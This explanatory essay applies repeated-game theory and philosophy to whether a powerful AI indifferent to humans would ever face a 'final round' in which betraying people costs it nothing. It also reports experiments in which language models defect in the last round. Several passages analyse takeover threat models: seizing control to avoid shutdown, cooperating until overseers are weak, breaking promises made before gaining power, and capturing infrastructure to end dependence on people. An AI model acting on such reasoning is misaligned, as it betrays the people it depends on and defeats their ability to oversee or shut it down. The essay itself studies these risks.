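# Whether an advanced AI would ever face a true final round with no future partners

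## What would count as a final round for an AI?

A final round is a situation in which no one able to affect an agent's goals will respond later to what it does now. For example, someone who sells a faulty car on the day he leaves the country for good need not worry much about the buyer's opinion of him. Two parties who expect to need each other again can deal honestly for years, even if they care nothing for each other. A final round lacks this influence of expected later dealings on present behavior, which game theorists call the shadow of the future.

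For people, final rounds are mostly small and local. An AI far more capable than any person might conceivably reach one in which it no longer had to consider anyone's response. Some proposals for living safely beside AIs that do not care about humans, such as letting them own property, depend on the AI always having something to lose later. If the AI can reach a final round, these proposals fail when they are needed most.

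### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The simplest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the familiar story of a prosecutor who invites two accomplices in separate cells to inform on each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

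In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other ("defect"), which means taking a short-term gain at the other's expense. Each gets a reward R if both cooperate and P if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets T, for temptation, and the other gets S, for sucker, with T > R > P > S. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of slides from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. Betrayal is always the better move, because it brings 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner betrays. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

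Repetition can change the answer. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. (The same symbol can stand for how much an agent values tomorrow's payoff relative to today's; the mathematics comes out nearly the same.) Now suppose the other player follows a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone betrays, then betray for ever. Against such a partner the two options are worth

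cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

betraying now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Betrayal gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ is at least one half. For any payoffs the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Jackson and colleagues calculate that raising the temptation from 5 to 10 raises the threshold to 7/9. They add that the threat must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest when the time comes. Grim trigger meets this requirement because once both players expect betrayal forever, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

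The result depends on the players never knowing that a given round is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, both betray, because no later round remains in which either could be punished. In the ninth, each knows the other will betray in the tenth regardless, so neither gains by cooperating and both betray again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and each one before it, back to the first. Working backward from the last move in this way is called backward induction. Real players seldom behave like this until the last few rounds, and theorists have described finite games in which cooperation survives, but the conclusion is hard to avoid when the players are fully rational and know that the others are too.

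The players may not need to know exactly when the last round will come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kavka pointed out in 1983 that the induction works if both players know any upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years cannot serve the same customer more than a trillion times, and on this argument that limit is enough to rule out cooperation from the first sale. Hardly anyone would believe this of a real shop. To start the induction, the shopkeeper and customer would each have to calculate the exact day when future trade stops being worth protecting, and each would have to be sure that the other had done the same. So the fact that an AI will not last forever does not show that it will face a final round in any sense that affects what it does today.

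### What a betrayer stands to lose

The textbook version also takes it for granted that betrayal meets a response. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, lists as a common assumption in this work that every agent instantly observes what every other agent does. A very capable AI might escape notice, or it might face a response too feeble to matter. Three more quantities bring these possibilities in. Let G be the one-time gain from betrayal, q the chance that someone notices and responds, and L what the betrayer then loses in each later round. The loss starts in the next round if there is one, so its expected total, given a response, is δL + δ²L + …, or Lδ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

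G ≤ q · L · δ/(1 − δ).

With G = 5 − 3 = 2, L = 3 − 1 = 2 and q = 1, this gives the same threshold as before, one half. The table shows how the required q changes with the other numbers.

| Gain G | Loss L per later round | δ | Total loss if someone responds | Chance of a response needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | about 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 198 | about 1% |
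| 2 | 0 | any | 0 | no chance is enough |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.99 | 198 | no chance is enough |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.9995 | 3,998 | about 50% |

At δ = 0.99, an AI with ordinary temptations should cooperate even if it thinks it has a 98% chance of getting away with a betrayal. This strong result explains much of the appeal of the idea that a long future keeps powerful agents honest. But q and L multiply everything else, so if either is zero, the right-hand side is zero however close δ comes to 1. And if the prize is 2,000, the loss from certain punishment at δ = 0.99 is still only a tenth of the gain from betrayal. A longer future could make up that difference, as the last row shows, but only because L is still above zero.

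The formula ignores, among other things, how long news of a betrayal takes to spread. If the news takes a hundred rounds to reach anyone who will act on it, the expected loss at δ = 0.99 shrinks by almost two thirds. Moon and Conitzer studied such delays on random networks and found a sharp switch between everyone cooperating and everyone betraying.

The other is that G is a one-time gain. Some betrayals, like seizing land or machines, keep producing gains. If the betrayer gains g in this round and in every later one, the total gain is g/(1 − δ), and the condition reduces to g ≤ δqL. Once δ is near 1, making the future longer still has almost no effect, because it increases the betrayer's total gain as fast as its expected loss. The outcome then depends on whether the betrayer gains more per round than it can expect others to make it lose.

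### Three ways for a round to be final

Each factor on the right-hand side can fall to zero, and each time the round becomes final for a different reason.

A round can be final because time runs out, which means δ = 0. Examples are the tenth round of ten and the situation of an AI that knows its operators will delete it tonight and cares about nothing that happens afterwards.

A final round can also occur when no remaining party can hurt or help the AI (L = 0). The AI may have millions of years ahead of it, and everyone may know what it did, but nothing they do in response affects its goals.

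Another possibility is that q = 0 because nobody sees what the AI does, even though others could and would punish it severely if they knew. q is also zero if everyone knows but nobody cares enough to respond, which is easy to forget when the victims are humans and the witnesses are other AIs.

When G is very large, the agent betrays because the gain exceeds the penalty that will follow. The round is not final, because others will still respond. An AI could therefore have good reason to betray humans without ever facing a final round, and showing that it will always face some penalty would not show that the penalty deters it.

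For L to be zero, others must be unable to help the agent as well as unable to hurt it. An agent beyond all punishment may still want things that others make. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If humans can punish theft, the AI trades. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival AI, it takes less so as not to drive them away. If there is no rival, a sufficiently patient AI still leaves people part of what they produce, because they will produce more next year. Even an AI without that long-term stake has a reason to pay for goods that humans have not yet made and could refuse to make. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. L stays positive in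 these cases because the AI wants output that humans can withhold. An AI that could make everything it wanted by itself with fewer resources would lose nothing when humans stopped working, so its patience would not protect them.

### A long future is not the same as needing others

People often run the two together, perhaps because for human beings they nearly always come together. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a model in which they come apart. An AI earns a reward r at every step. While humans control it, they shut it down with probability p per step. At any time it can pay a one-off cost C to seize control for good, after which no one can shut it down. If γ is the weight it puts on the next step relative to this one (the discounting version of δ), then

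leaving humans in control is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

taking over at once is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, leaving humans in control is worth about 50 times r, and taking over is worth 99 times r, less C. Takeover is therefore better for the AI unless C exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 the figures are about 9.2 and 9, so this less patient AI would leave humans in control even if C were zero. The far-sighted AI is the dangerous one here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience favors cooperation.

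The difference is who is left afterwards. Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds, and his formal model leaves out competing AIs, so nobody remains who could respond. The AI's concern for its future then only gives it reason to secure that future. In the repeated game, the same concern gives it reason to keep a partner. Whether a patient agent treats others well therefore depends on how much control they have over what happens later.

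An AI has a decisive advantage if it is powerful enough to prevail over everyone else combined, with no realistic chance of later retaliation. This would push L towards zero and probably raise G, since the AI could take everything that anyone owns. A peer AI is another AI strong enough that its help or hostility matters to the first, so its presence keeps L above zero. A hidden observer is someone the AI cannot detect who may see its conduct and later reward or punish it. The possibility of hidden observers could keep the AI's own estimates of q and L above zero even when everyone it can detect is powerless.

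### Which AI the question is about

The AI in question is capable, long-lived and indifferent to humans. Indifferent means that human welfare has no weight in its goals, for or against, so it treats people well or badly depending on what it gains by doing so. Long-lived means that it expects to pursue its goals far into the future, which rules out the easy case of an AI that is about to end.

An AI that values keeping its word for its own sake falls outside the question, because the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If breaking a promise lowered such an AI's payoff by more than 2 units, betraying a cooperative partner would be worth less to it than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so it would not be tempted even in the last round. Whether AIs will be like that is a separate dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research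 Institute doubt it in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They think evolution gave humans a general distaste for cheating because it could not easily produce people who keep their word only when their reputation is at stake, and they see little reason to expect AI training to find the same shortcut.

They also describe a way to get cooperation in a single round with no future. In tournaments between programs that could read each other's code, researchers at their institute built one called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate. They argue that two superintelligent AIs might make similar bargains, but that humans could not take part, because no human can read an AI's mind well enough to check what it will do once it has matured.

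### The two views

On one view, concern for the future always restrains such an AI because, however strong it grows, it will live among others whose conduct it cannot fully control. Other AIs would learn how it treated humans and deal with it accordingly. It would also want its own property to be safe, and so would want a legal and property order in which nobody loses everything just for being weak. Assadi centres *The case for AI property rights* on this second point, arguing that AIs that violently took humans' property would each have to wonder who might be next. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) treats the same concern for the security of property in general as a reason against killing humans as well as robbing them. Even an AI that had outgrown these concerns could not be certain that nobody was watching.

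The opposing view is that a decisive advantage ends all such dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people in ordinary life rarely know they will never meet again, and that a repeated game with a random end is usually the better model. But sometimes, they write on If Anyone Builds It, "it is pretty obvious that the game is over", as when one side becomes so strong that it can betray the other with no realistic prospect of retaliation. They believe a superintelligence would be that much stronger than humanity, whatever it had promised while people could still switch it off. Assadi agrees about one case, which he thinks is unlikely. A lone AI that could kill everyone and rebuild without them, he writes, would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything".

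## Does a long future by itself make cooperation pay?

A long-lived AI would easily meet the condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since with the usual payoffs the discount factor δ only has to reach one half. But meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, because constant mutual betrayal is also an equilibrium, even when two players expect to meet for a very long time.

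### Many ways to share a long future

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version in which players discount the future and every threat must be worth carrying out. A player's reservation value is the lowest average payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this value is 1, because someone who always betrays gets at least 1 whatever the other does. If two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than their reservation value can arise in equilibrium. For three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward players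 for helping to punish someone else.

The proof describes how players could enforce any such outcome. They follow some pattern of play. If one departs from it, both switch to actions that hold down each other's payoffs. They do this for a set number of rounds, long enough to cancel the gain from departing, and then return to the pattern. If either player shirks during the punishment, it starts again.

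The pattern need not be fair. If A cooperates in every round while B betrays A in three rounds out of five, A averages 1.2 and B averages 4.2. Sufficiently patient players can keep this up forever because 1.2 is more than 1, and A accepts it because rebelling would bring even less. A powerful AI could have this kind of relationship with humanity, and people might accept worse terms if it could leave them worse off for resisting. The theorem therefore shows that patient players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to think they will.

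A long future does at least make cooperation less risky. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) describe a stricter test that economists use for players who are unsure of each other. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to betray from the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, starting with cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if δ is above 0.6. At δ = 0.99, a chance of about 0.5% that the partner plays grim trigger is enough. This is a better argument than the folk theorem that a long future favors cooperation, though it still assumes that the partner's cooperation is worth having.

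### If usable resources run out

Even an AI that never aged would probably run out of usable energy eventually. If there is a last deal, backward induction seems to threaten cooperation in every earlier deal, even those made billions of years before.

How the game ends affects whether backward induction applies. If the amount at stake shrinks by 1% each round and never reaches zero, the game is equivalent to one with constant stakes and δ = 0.99, and it has no last round from which the induction could start. But if the supply stops at a definite point, betrayal is the better move in the last round however small the stakes are, and the induction runs backward from there as usual.

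The induction requires common knowledge of the number of rounds, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a proof that a very small departure from this is enough to make cooperation possible. Advanced AIs might come closer to common knowledge than people do, since they could work out the physics and perhaps inspect each other's reasoning. But when resources run out depends on future decisions about how fast to use them. A distant physical end therefore looks like a weak reason to betray anyone now, though it would become a stronger one once resources ran low and the parties could count the remaining deals.

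Agents that learn by trial and error may take a long time to reach the conclusion that follows immediately from backward induction. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations that played a fixed number of rounds and in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but it could flourish for long periods first. An AI that reasons well would not need that time to reach the same conclusion.

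### A small doubt about the other player

Even if both players know exactly when the game will end, they may cooperate for most of it. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this takes only a small doubt of the right kind.

If we rescale the textbook payoffs so that mutual betrayal is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1, then betraying a cooperator is worth 2 and being the only one to cooperate is worth −½. One player, Row, is an ordinary self-interested player. The other, Column, thinks there is a small chance ε that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

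If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies, so both betray in every remaining round and each gets a payoff of 0 per round.

Column can cooperate until Row first betrays, then betray in every later round. With n rounds left, this strategy earns n if Row is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most ½ otherwise. If Column gives probability ε to Row being a tit-for-tat player, the strategy's expected value is at least εn − ½. With ε at 1% and 1,000 rounds left, that is 9.5, so Column has good reason to keep cooperation going.

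Row can do almost as well as Column simply by copying Column's moves, and so has a large future income to protect. Betrayal would bring Row at most 2 now and nothing afterwards. Kreps and colleagues prove that Row will certainly keep up the tit-for-tat act while more than

(2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain, where a is the payoff for betraying a cooperator and b the payoff for being betrayed. With a = 2 and b = −½ this comes to 6/ε + 2, or 602 rounds for a doubt of 1%. If the players also avoid equilibria that both could improve on, neither betrays until at most 603 rounds remain. This number does not grow with the length of the game, so in a game of a million rounds they would cooperate more than 99.9% of the time. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, and betrayal might start much later.

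Column may even know that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then keeps pretending otherwise, and Column pretends to believe it, because both earn more that way. The same is true of doubts further up the chain, such as whether Column knows that Row knows that Column knows.

Other plausible doubts do not work as well. If Column suspects that Row simply enjoys mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that Column does not enjoy it, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. If each suspects the other of enjoying it, cooperation becomes possible but other equilibria remain. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a long finite game can support any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless one, including unfair outcomes, depending on the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other.

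If an AI has a distant but known end, the result suggests that it would cooperate for most of the time and defect near the end. The result also weakens as AIs get to know each other better. The formula's 602 rounds become about six million if the doubt is one in a million, and AIs that could read each other's code might have no doubt.

### Agents that cannot tell whether they will meet again

People often treat strangers well even when they have little reason to expect to meet them again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used simulations to test whether this could be a by-product of ordinary reciprocity. An agent that mistakes a repeated encounter for a one-off can lose a whole series of beneficial exchanges, while the opposite mistake wastes one kind act.

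Each simulation had 500 agents and ran for 10,000 generations. The program paired agents at random for either a one-off or a repeated encounter. Repeated encounters lasted between 2 and 100 rounds on average, depending on the simulation. In each round, an agent that cooperated gave up 1 unit and its partner gained between 1.5 and 10 units, again depending on the simulation. Before choosing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters, but the two ranges overlapped, so the agent could never be certain which kind of encounter it was in. The agent then played either tit-for-tat or constant betrayal. Agents that gained more units were more likely to leave offspring.

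In 3,000 of the runs, agents used Bayes' rule to form the best possible belief about whether each encounter was one-off or repeated. How often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off could evolve, and it started near zero. In one typical case, half of all encounters were one-off, the benefit of cooperating was three times the cost, and agents who believed an encounter was one-off were wrong 16% of the time. Those agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated encounters averaged 5 rounds, and 96% when they averaged 10. With a clearer signal, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, but agents who held it still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated encounters averaged 10 rounds.

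Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution set how much evidence they needed before concluding that an encounter was one-off. With the 3:1 benefit, these agents evolved to cooperate in about 60% of the encounters that really were one-off and to betray in only 1% of repeated ones. The general pattern held when agents betrayed by accident one time in twenty and met a partner that never forgave.

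Does this carry over to an AI that can estimate the odds well? Part of it does. The agents that used Bayes' rule already had ideal beliefs, so poor calculation does not explain why they cooperated. Let r be the true chance that an apparently one-off encounter will turn out to be repeated, b the benefit of a cooperative act, c its cost, and w the chance of another round in a repeated encounter. If partners nearly always cooperate in repeated encounters, the algebra in the paper's supplement reduces to a simple rule: cooperate when

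r · (b − c) · w/(1 − w) > c.

For b = 3, c = 1 and an average of 10 rounds, cooperating is the better choice whenever r, the chance of further dealings, is above about 5.6%. A perfectly selfish and well-informed AI should therefore also cooperate if that chance is 7%.

But an AI could work out the odds separately for every signal instead of sorting encounters into two bins. In the 16% case (where the average signals differ by two standard deviations), it would then cooperate in about 66% of the encounters that really were one-off. That figure falls to 29% at three standard deviations and about 3% at five, so an AI that judged the situation well enough would betray its partner in almost every encounter that was really final. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, the clarity of the signal explained only about 1% of the variation in how cooperative agents became, but the simulations never went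 beyond three standard deviations.

A longer future has the opposite effect. If repeated encounters average 100 rounds, the chance r needed for cooperation drops to about 0.5%. Whether an advanced AI cooperates therefore depends on whether its estimates improve faster than the value of possible future dealings grows. If r fell to practically zero, an AI that calculates each case separately would betray, unless it had the general distaste for cheating that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt training would produce.

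### What people do near the end

When people know which round is the last, they cooperate less as it approaches, but some still cooperate to the end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, draws on earlier experiments to put human cooperation in the last round of such games at between 10% and 20%. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on people and found that it predicted their play well. Duffy and colleagues report that cooperation in that experiment increased with the chance that a player's partner was a tit-for-tat robot.

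When games end at random, people cooperate more if the continuation probability (δ) is higher, but the effect is smaller than theory would suggest. Using a statistical model of earlier experiments, Duffy and colleagues estimate that inexperienced players paired with other people would cooperate in the first round about 46% of the time at δ = 0.1 and 56% at δ = 0.7. After 25 games, the rates would be 16% and 63%.

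Such figures mix many motives, since players may care about or misjudge each other. Duffy and colleagues removed most of these by having people play a computer that followed grim trigger, and telling them so. Players got 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual betrayal, while a lone betrayer got 120. The best strategy was therefore to cooperate throughout if δ was above one half and to betray throughout if it was below. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games at six values of δ.

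First-round cooperation among the students rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response than estimated for people playing people. Yet only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. More than half the players in each group cooperated at least once after triggering the robot's permanent betrayal, when cooperating could only lower their score. At δ = 0.4, where betrayal was the best choice, more than half cooperated in the first round.

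Many players also cooperated for a while and then betrayed their partners, apparently because they believed the last round was due, although the chance of another round never changed. Students did this in 10% of games in the first half of the experiment and 14% in the second. A random ending does not fully prevent final-round behavior if players start to expect the end anyway.

### What AI models do near the end

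In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran similar games with large language models, entering them in evolutionary tournaments with ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Most tournaments started with 24 players, two of each kind, and had five phases. After each phase, the better-scoring kinds gained players and the others lost them. The researchers gave the models the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and told them to maximize their total score.

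When that termination probability was 10%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88%. At 25%, the figures were 77% and 87%. At 75%, δ is only 0.25, and betrayal scores higher than cooperation even against grim trigger. Gemini then cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and the OpenAI model in 95.7%. The number of Gemini players grew from 2 to 16 of the 24, while the OpenAI players died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled the models' explanations for their moves. In the 75% tournament, nearly all of Gemini's explanations mentioned the time horizon, compared with only 3 of the 10 usable ones from the OpenAI model. They ran each tournament once, with small models that are now old, so the contrast may not hold for either company's models in general.

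In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, rather than having it play matches. They called the moves L and R to avoid the usual prisoner's dilemma terms. When they raised the stopping probability from 1% to 10%, 20% and 50%, Claude and Llama did not change their strategies. Gemini became less willing to cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less willing after exploiting the other player or after mutual betrayal. GPT-4o changed in no consistent direction.

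In a separate test, the five models played each other over ten rounds. When told there would be at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When told there would be exactly ten, GPT-5 betrayed in the last round of every game but never earlier, while the other four cooperated to the end. Betrayal in the last round scores higher whatever the partner does, so the four missed a gain that required no backward induction.

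Affonso tested 25 models, including several newer ones, in more than 50,000 trials of 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so 57% of the time in the last, well above the human range. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% until the ninth round and then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. The table compares the main results.

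| Model | Study | Cooperation with a longer future | Cooperation at or near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Payne and Alloui-Cros | 85% (10% termination) | 2.2% (75% termination) |
| GPT-4o mini | Payne and Alloui-Cros | 88% (10% termination) | 95.7% (75% termination) |
| GPT-5 | Pal and colleagues | 100% (rounds 1 to 9) | 0% (round 10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | Pal and colleagues | 100% (rounds 1 to 9) | 100% (round 10) |
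| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affonso | 99–100% (round 1) | 57% (round 10) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Affonso | 87% (round 1) | 0% (round 10) |
| GPT-5 Nano | Affonso | under 3% (every round) | under 3% (round 10) |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as Kreps and colleagues would predict for a player who protects a reputation until it is no longer useful. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models' explanations often mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then turned to strategy and defection. Claude's behavior is harder to interpret. Its explanations still referred to fairness in the last round, which would fit a model that values cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso accepts that Claude may simply not apply backward induction to such choices. Retaliation may also explain part of the decline from nearly 100% to 57%, since some of Claude's partners had betrayed it earlier.

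More capable models may be more likely to notice the last round, but the evidence is thin. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, while smaller models ignored the difference. None of them treated a known last round differently. The paper attributes the endgame betrayal that Affonso observed to a capability that appears only in larger models. But capability can't fully explain the betrayal, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were both leading models and ended up 57 points apart. Models may also betray without noticing the end. The reasoning models in *SODE* (2026) often worked out the expected payoff of a single turn and betrayed on that basis, as if the repeated game had no later turns.

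### What matrix games can show about an AI with power

These experiments establish that an AI can cooperate for nine rounds and betray in the tenth merely because it knows the tenth is the last. An AI's good behavior when many rounds remain is therefore poor evidence of how it would act in a final round. The results from Claude are some evidence that capable models do not inevitably betray in the final round.

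These results are much weaker evidence about goals, because the models had nothing of their own at stake. Pal and colleagues changed the models' strategies by adding single sentences to their instructions. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini betrayed almost constantly when told "Maximize your own number of points", and all five models switched to betrayal when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible. So the default results may mostly reflect how each model interprets a vague request. An AI that already had strong aims of its own would be more like the models with the added sentence.

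Small design mistakes can also change what a result means. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects one such mistake from an earlier version, which had scored models against the prediction for a game with a known last round. The models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15, but they were never told when the game would end, so their cooperation was not a failure of backward induction.

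The larger limitation is that the matrix is fixed. A betrayer gets 5 points and then meets the same partner, with the same moves and the same ability to retaliate. The experimenter also sets δ, and players can't change it. An AI with real power could use what it gained from one betrayal to weaken the other side before the next round, or to make itself harder to switch off. It could therefore cooperate while its partner was dangerous and then bring about the final round itself, which no player in these experiments could do.

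## Does a decisive advantage end dependence on others?

An AI able to bring about a final round would gain little from doing so if it still needed others afterwards. In section III of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume considered what happens when one side stops needing the other. He argued that people respect property and keep promises because doing so is useful to them. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with ownership, and after a shipwreck nobody would blame a survivor for grabbing whatever might save him.

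Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat such creatures gently, but justice would not bind us, and they could own nothing securely: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." If an AI had a decisive advantage, humans would be the weak species. On Hume's account, only the AI's compassion would then protect them, so they would have no protection from an AI that was indifferent to them.

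Hume's weak creatures may still be useful to their masters, who take what they want from them. Hume also described beings that need nobody, because each one has every faculty required to survive and reproduce. But L, the betrayer's loss in each later round, can be zero even if the masters are not self-sufficient, as long as they can force the weak creatures to work.

Hume wrote that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, yet women can commonly "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. People might do the same with several AIs that ruled jointly, but not with a single AI or with several that had merged into one agent, because there would be no separate members to win over.

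### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes tried to show that breaking agreements is unwise even for someone who hopes to escape everyone's power. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), an imaginary opponent called the Foole asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him, especially if the gain would be large enough to let him ignore "the power of other men". One of his examples is Jupiter, whom the ancients believed to be the avenger of injustice even though he had overthrown his own father.

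Hobbes limits the question to agreements that some authority can enforce and agreements where the other side has already done its part. Humans who had let an AI grow powerful in return for a promise would have done their part.

Hobbes's main reply is that nobody can survive by his own strength or wit alone where no common power keeps order, so everyone needs allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, others will accept him as one only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their mistakes. Even if he gets away with it, Hobbes holds that luck does not make his choice reasonable. Hobbes argues similarly that a rebel who seizes a throne could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and that his success teaches others to rebel against him.

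Hobbes's reply mostly fails if the betrayer needs no allies, because it assumes that no human is strong enough to do without others. An AI with a decisive advantage is by definition an exception. It could expect to succeed, and people would be too weak to follow its example. But Hobbes's requirement that success be foreseeable still applies to an AI that is unsure of its strength, and his point about allies applies to one that needs help gaining its advantage.

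### How the game could end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern version of the Foole's case. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination".

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself. While others are about as strong as it is, it may do best by cooperating with them, but only as long as cooperation serves its goal. For example, an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would turn on humanity once it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might reach that point because it could become what he calls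 a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition that can decide policy for the whole world.

An AI with a universe to expand into might still take the Earth from us. Bostrom argues that extra resources nearly always have some use and that mature technology would make them easy to collect. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep building equipment to check that it had really made 32. The Earth might be worth very little to such an AI, but if L is zero, the AI loses nothing later by betraying us, so even a tiny gain is enough reason to do it.

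Humans might try to strike a bargain with an AI before it gains a decisive advantage. In the online resources to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI that people could still shut down. People agree to let it grow, and in exchange it promises humanity a large share of the universe. The trouble is that humans keep their side of the deal first, and when the AI's turn comes, nobody can force it to keep its promise. If Anyone Builds It applies this to a case where both sides badly want a deal, because a reckless developer is two months away from a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the young AI.

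Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the deal fails even then, because humans cannot read the AI's mind to check its promise. They compare the humans to someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad should pay only if the chance that it works is at least 80%. Dealers who notice that he can't tell the difference will offer him broken cars. The AI could offer tools for checking its honesty, but humans would have no way to check the tools.

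People who argue that an advanced AI could face a final round accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. Their argument is about what an AI would do after gaining a decisive advantage, so it depends on whether any AI could gain one.

### A final round without an end of time

Economic theory offers an example of how an agent with an endless future can stop needing its partners. Foreign lenders have little power to make a government repay, and one explanation of why governments repay anyway is that they want to be able to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries, so lenders need direct sanctions, such as the power to disrupt a country's trade.

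Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years, forever. It borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 105 in each good year, and the lenders' only threat is never to lend to it again. One good year, the country decides not to repay. It deposits 100 of the 105 in a foreign bank and spends the other 5. In the next bad year, it withdraws the 100 instead of borrowing. In the following good year, it has no debt to repay, so it can deposit 100 and spend 5 again. It gains 5 every good year, even if the bank pays no interest. Real harvests are less predictable, but the same plan works if the country can also buy insurance and pay for it in advance. Lenders who foresee this will not lend on reputation alone.

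The country expects to last forever, everyone knows that it defaulted, and δ can be as close to 1 as we like. L is still zero, because the lenders can withhold only something that the country now provides for itself. The country funds this independence by saving the money it didn't repay. An AI that seized data centers, power stations and robot factories might likewise gain, in a single betrayal, what it used to need others for.

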